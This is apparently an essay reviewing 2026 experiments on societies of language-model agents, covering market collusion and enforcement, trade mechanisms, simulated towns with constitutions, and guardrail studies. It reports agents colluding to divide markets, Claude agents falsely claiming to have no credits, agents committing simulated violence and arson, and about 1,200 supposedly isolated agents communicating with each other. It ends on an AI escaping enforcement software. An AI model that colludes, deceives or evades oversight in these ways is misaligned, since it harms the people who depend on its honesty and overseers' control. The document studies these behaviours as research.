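Language models playing firms have divided markets among themselves without being told to. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to stop them. They used six pairings of models and ran each condition 90 times. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in half of the runs. The first method, a written ban in the agents' instructions, made no reliable difference. The second combined a public document listing offences, penalties and ways to regain good standing with software that checked the market results for evidence of offences and applied the penalties. Severe collusion then fell to five runs in 90 (5.6 percent).

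The agents disregarded the ban and treated the penalties as a business expense. More capable sellers might respond by dividing the market in ways the software couldn't detect, so this result may not last as agents improve.

Punishment works less well when the agents have to organise it themselves. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents playing a public goods game could pay to punish one another. This option slightly lowered contributions, whereas it usually raises them when people play.

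Agents seem better at using an enforcer that someone else provides. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) created a market of 18 agents told to care only about their own gains. Each agent made one of three goods and needed the other two, but a trader could take what a partner offered and deliver nothing in return. The best of the eight arrangements tested was a neutral software mediator that carried out trades for agents who chose to use it. The agents proposed and voted on how it should work. When Ng and Shen added hostile agents, the most effective attack reduced the honest agents' gains by 13 percent but didn't destroy the market.

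Even without cheating, market rules greatly affect how much AI agents gain from trade. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had four AI buyers and four AI sellers trade under five sets of rules, with the same private values each time. They achieved 89 percent of the possible gains when software collected sealed bids and matched buyers with sellers, but only 56 percent when each buyer met one random seller and both named a price. Random pairing would limit even perfect bargainers to about 84 percent on average, because some buyers meet sellers whose costs are too high. The agents lost about a third of that 84 percent by failing to agree, as people with private values often do. The best rules also differed between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved all the possible gains with sealed bids but only 35 percent in a market where traders arrived one by one and could accept earlier offers.

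### Five towns with the same constitution

The most ambitious of these experiments, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), let agents run five small towns, with ten agents in each, for 15 simulated days. The towns differed only in the language model used. All had the same roles, resources and constitution, which banned theft, violence and arson. Agents could vote on new laws at a town hall, and they died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them.

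| Model | Alive at the end | New constitutional articles | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | No crimes; 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | Crime continued throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | Violence and arson; all dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | Little crime, but nobody voted |
| All four models | 3 | 15 | Crime rose quickly, then levelled off |

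The constitution can't explain these differences, because every town had the same one and nothing enforced it. Agents could report crimes at the police station, but the reports had no effect. The Claude agents may have kept the peace because of their laws, or they may have had no inclination to attack anyone. But Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which Claude agents asked others for credits while falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town.

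In the town with all four models, Grok's agents broke rules in 0.4 percent of their actions, compared with 4.6 percent in the town where every agent ran on Grok. They may have adapted to more peaceful neighbours. But only three agents in the mixed town ran on Grok, so their assigned characters could also have made a large difference.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town, filled it with Grok agents and added enforcement. When software blocked crimes before they took effect, no crimes occurred in any run. When the software allowed crimes and penalised them afterwards, one agent, whose prompt had steered it towards crime, received 54 of the 57 penalties in one study. It typically committed its next crime about an hour of game time after a penalty. Penalties restrain only agents that care about them, but blocking restrained even this agent. All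 three researchers had helped to design the system they tested, though they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

Another of their studies divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the justice system dishonestly. That organisation let through 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. The victims kept filing complaints, and no agent proposed expelling the cheats, although the rules allowed it. People who live under corrupt courts often stop using them or try to replace them. These agents did neither, although they could have, which suggests they weren't looking for a way out of their institution.

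### Who supplied the rules and the motives?

In most of these experiments, people designed the main institutions before the agents arrived. The agents in the Claude town wrote 32 articles, but they were given the town hall, the voting rules and the idea of a constitution. The GPT-5-mini agents had the same town hall and didn't use it. The naming game is better evidence that shared rules can appear without a designer, because its agents settled on a word that nobody had proposed to the group. Outside planned experiments, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how they formed a hierarchy with its own management rules.

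Small changes in wording can also determine what agents do. In Rehm's fishery, adding one sentence to the prompt could move the share of agents approving their own removal from 2.5 percent to 91 percent. Training matters too, as the differences between developers' models show. Since these models were trained on text about constitutions, courts and the prisoner's dilemma, they may build familiar institutions because people did. A superintelligence whose aims didn't come from human text might not copy these institutions, but it could still find them useful for the same reasons people do.

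*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no experiment is yet a true society of AI agents. Its criteria for a society are that agents have their own objectives, shared rules and real autonomy, and that a large population of them interacts over time. Most experiments meet only some of these criteria. City St George's, University of London, notes that researchers usually test groups of agents at one fixed size, which is a problem if larger groups behave differently, as they did in the naming game.

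The agents also had few ways to leave or take over the institutions they were given. Those in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town couldn't attack the software that enforced its rules, which is one of the first things a superintelligence might try to escape.
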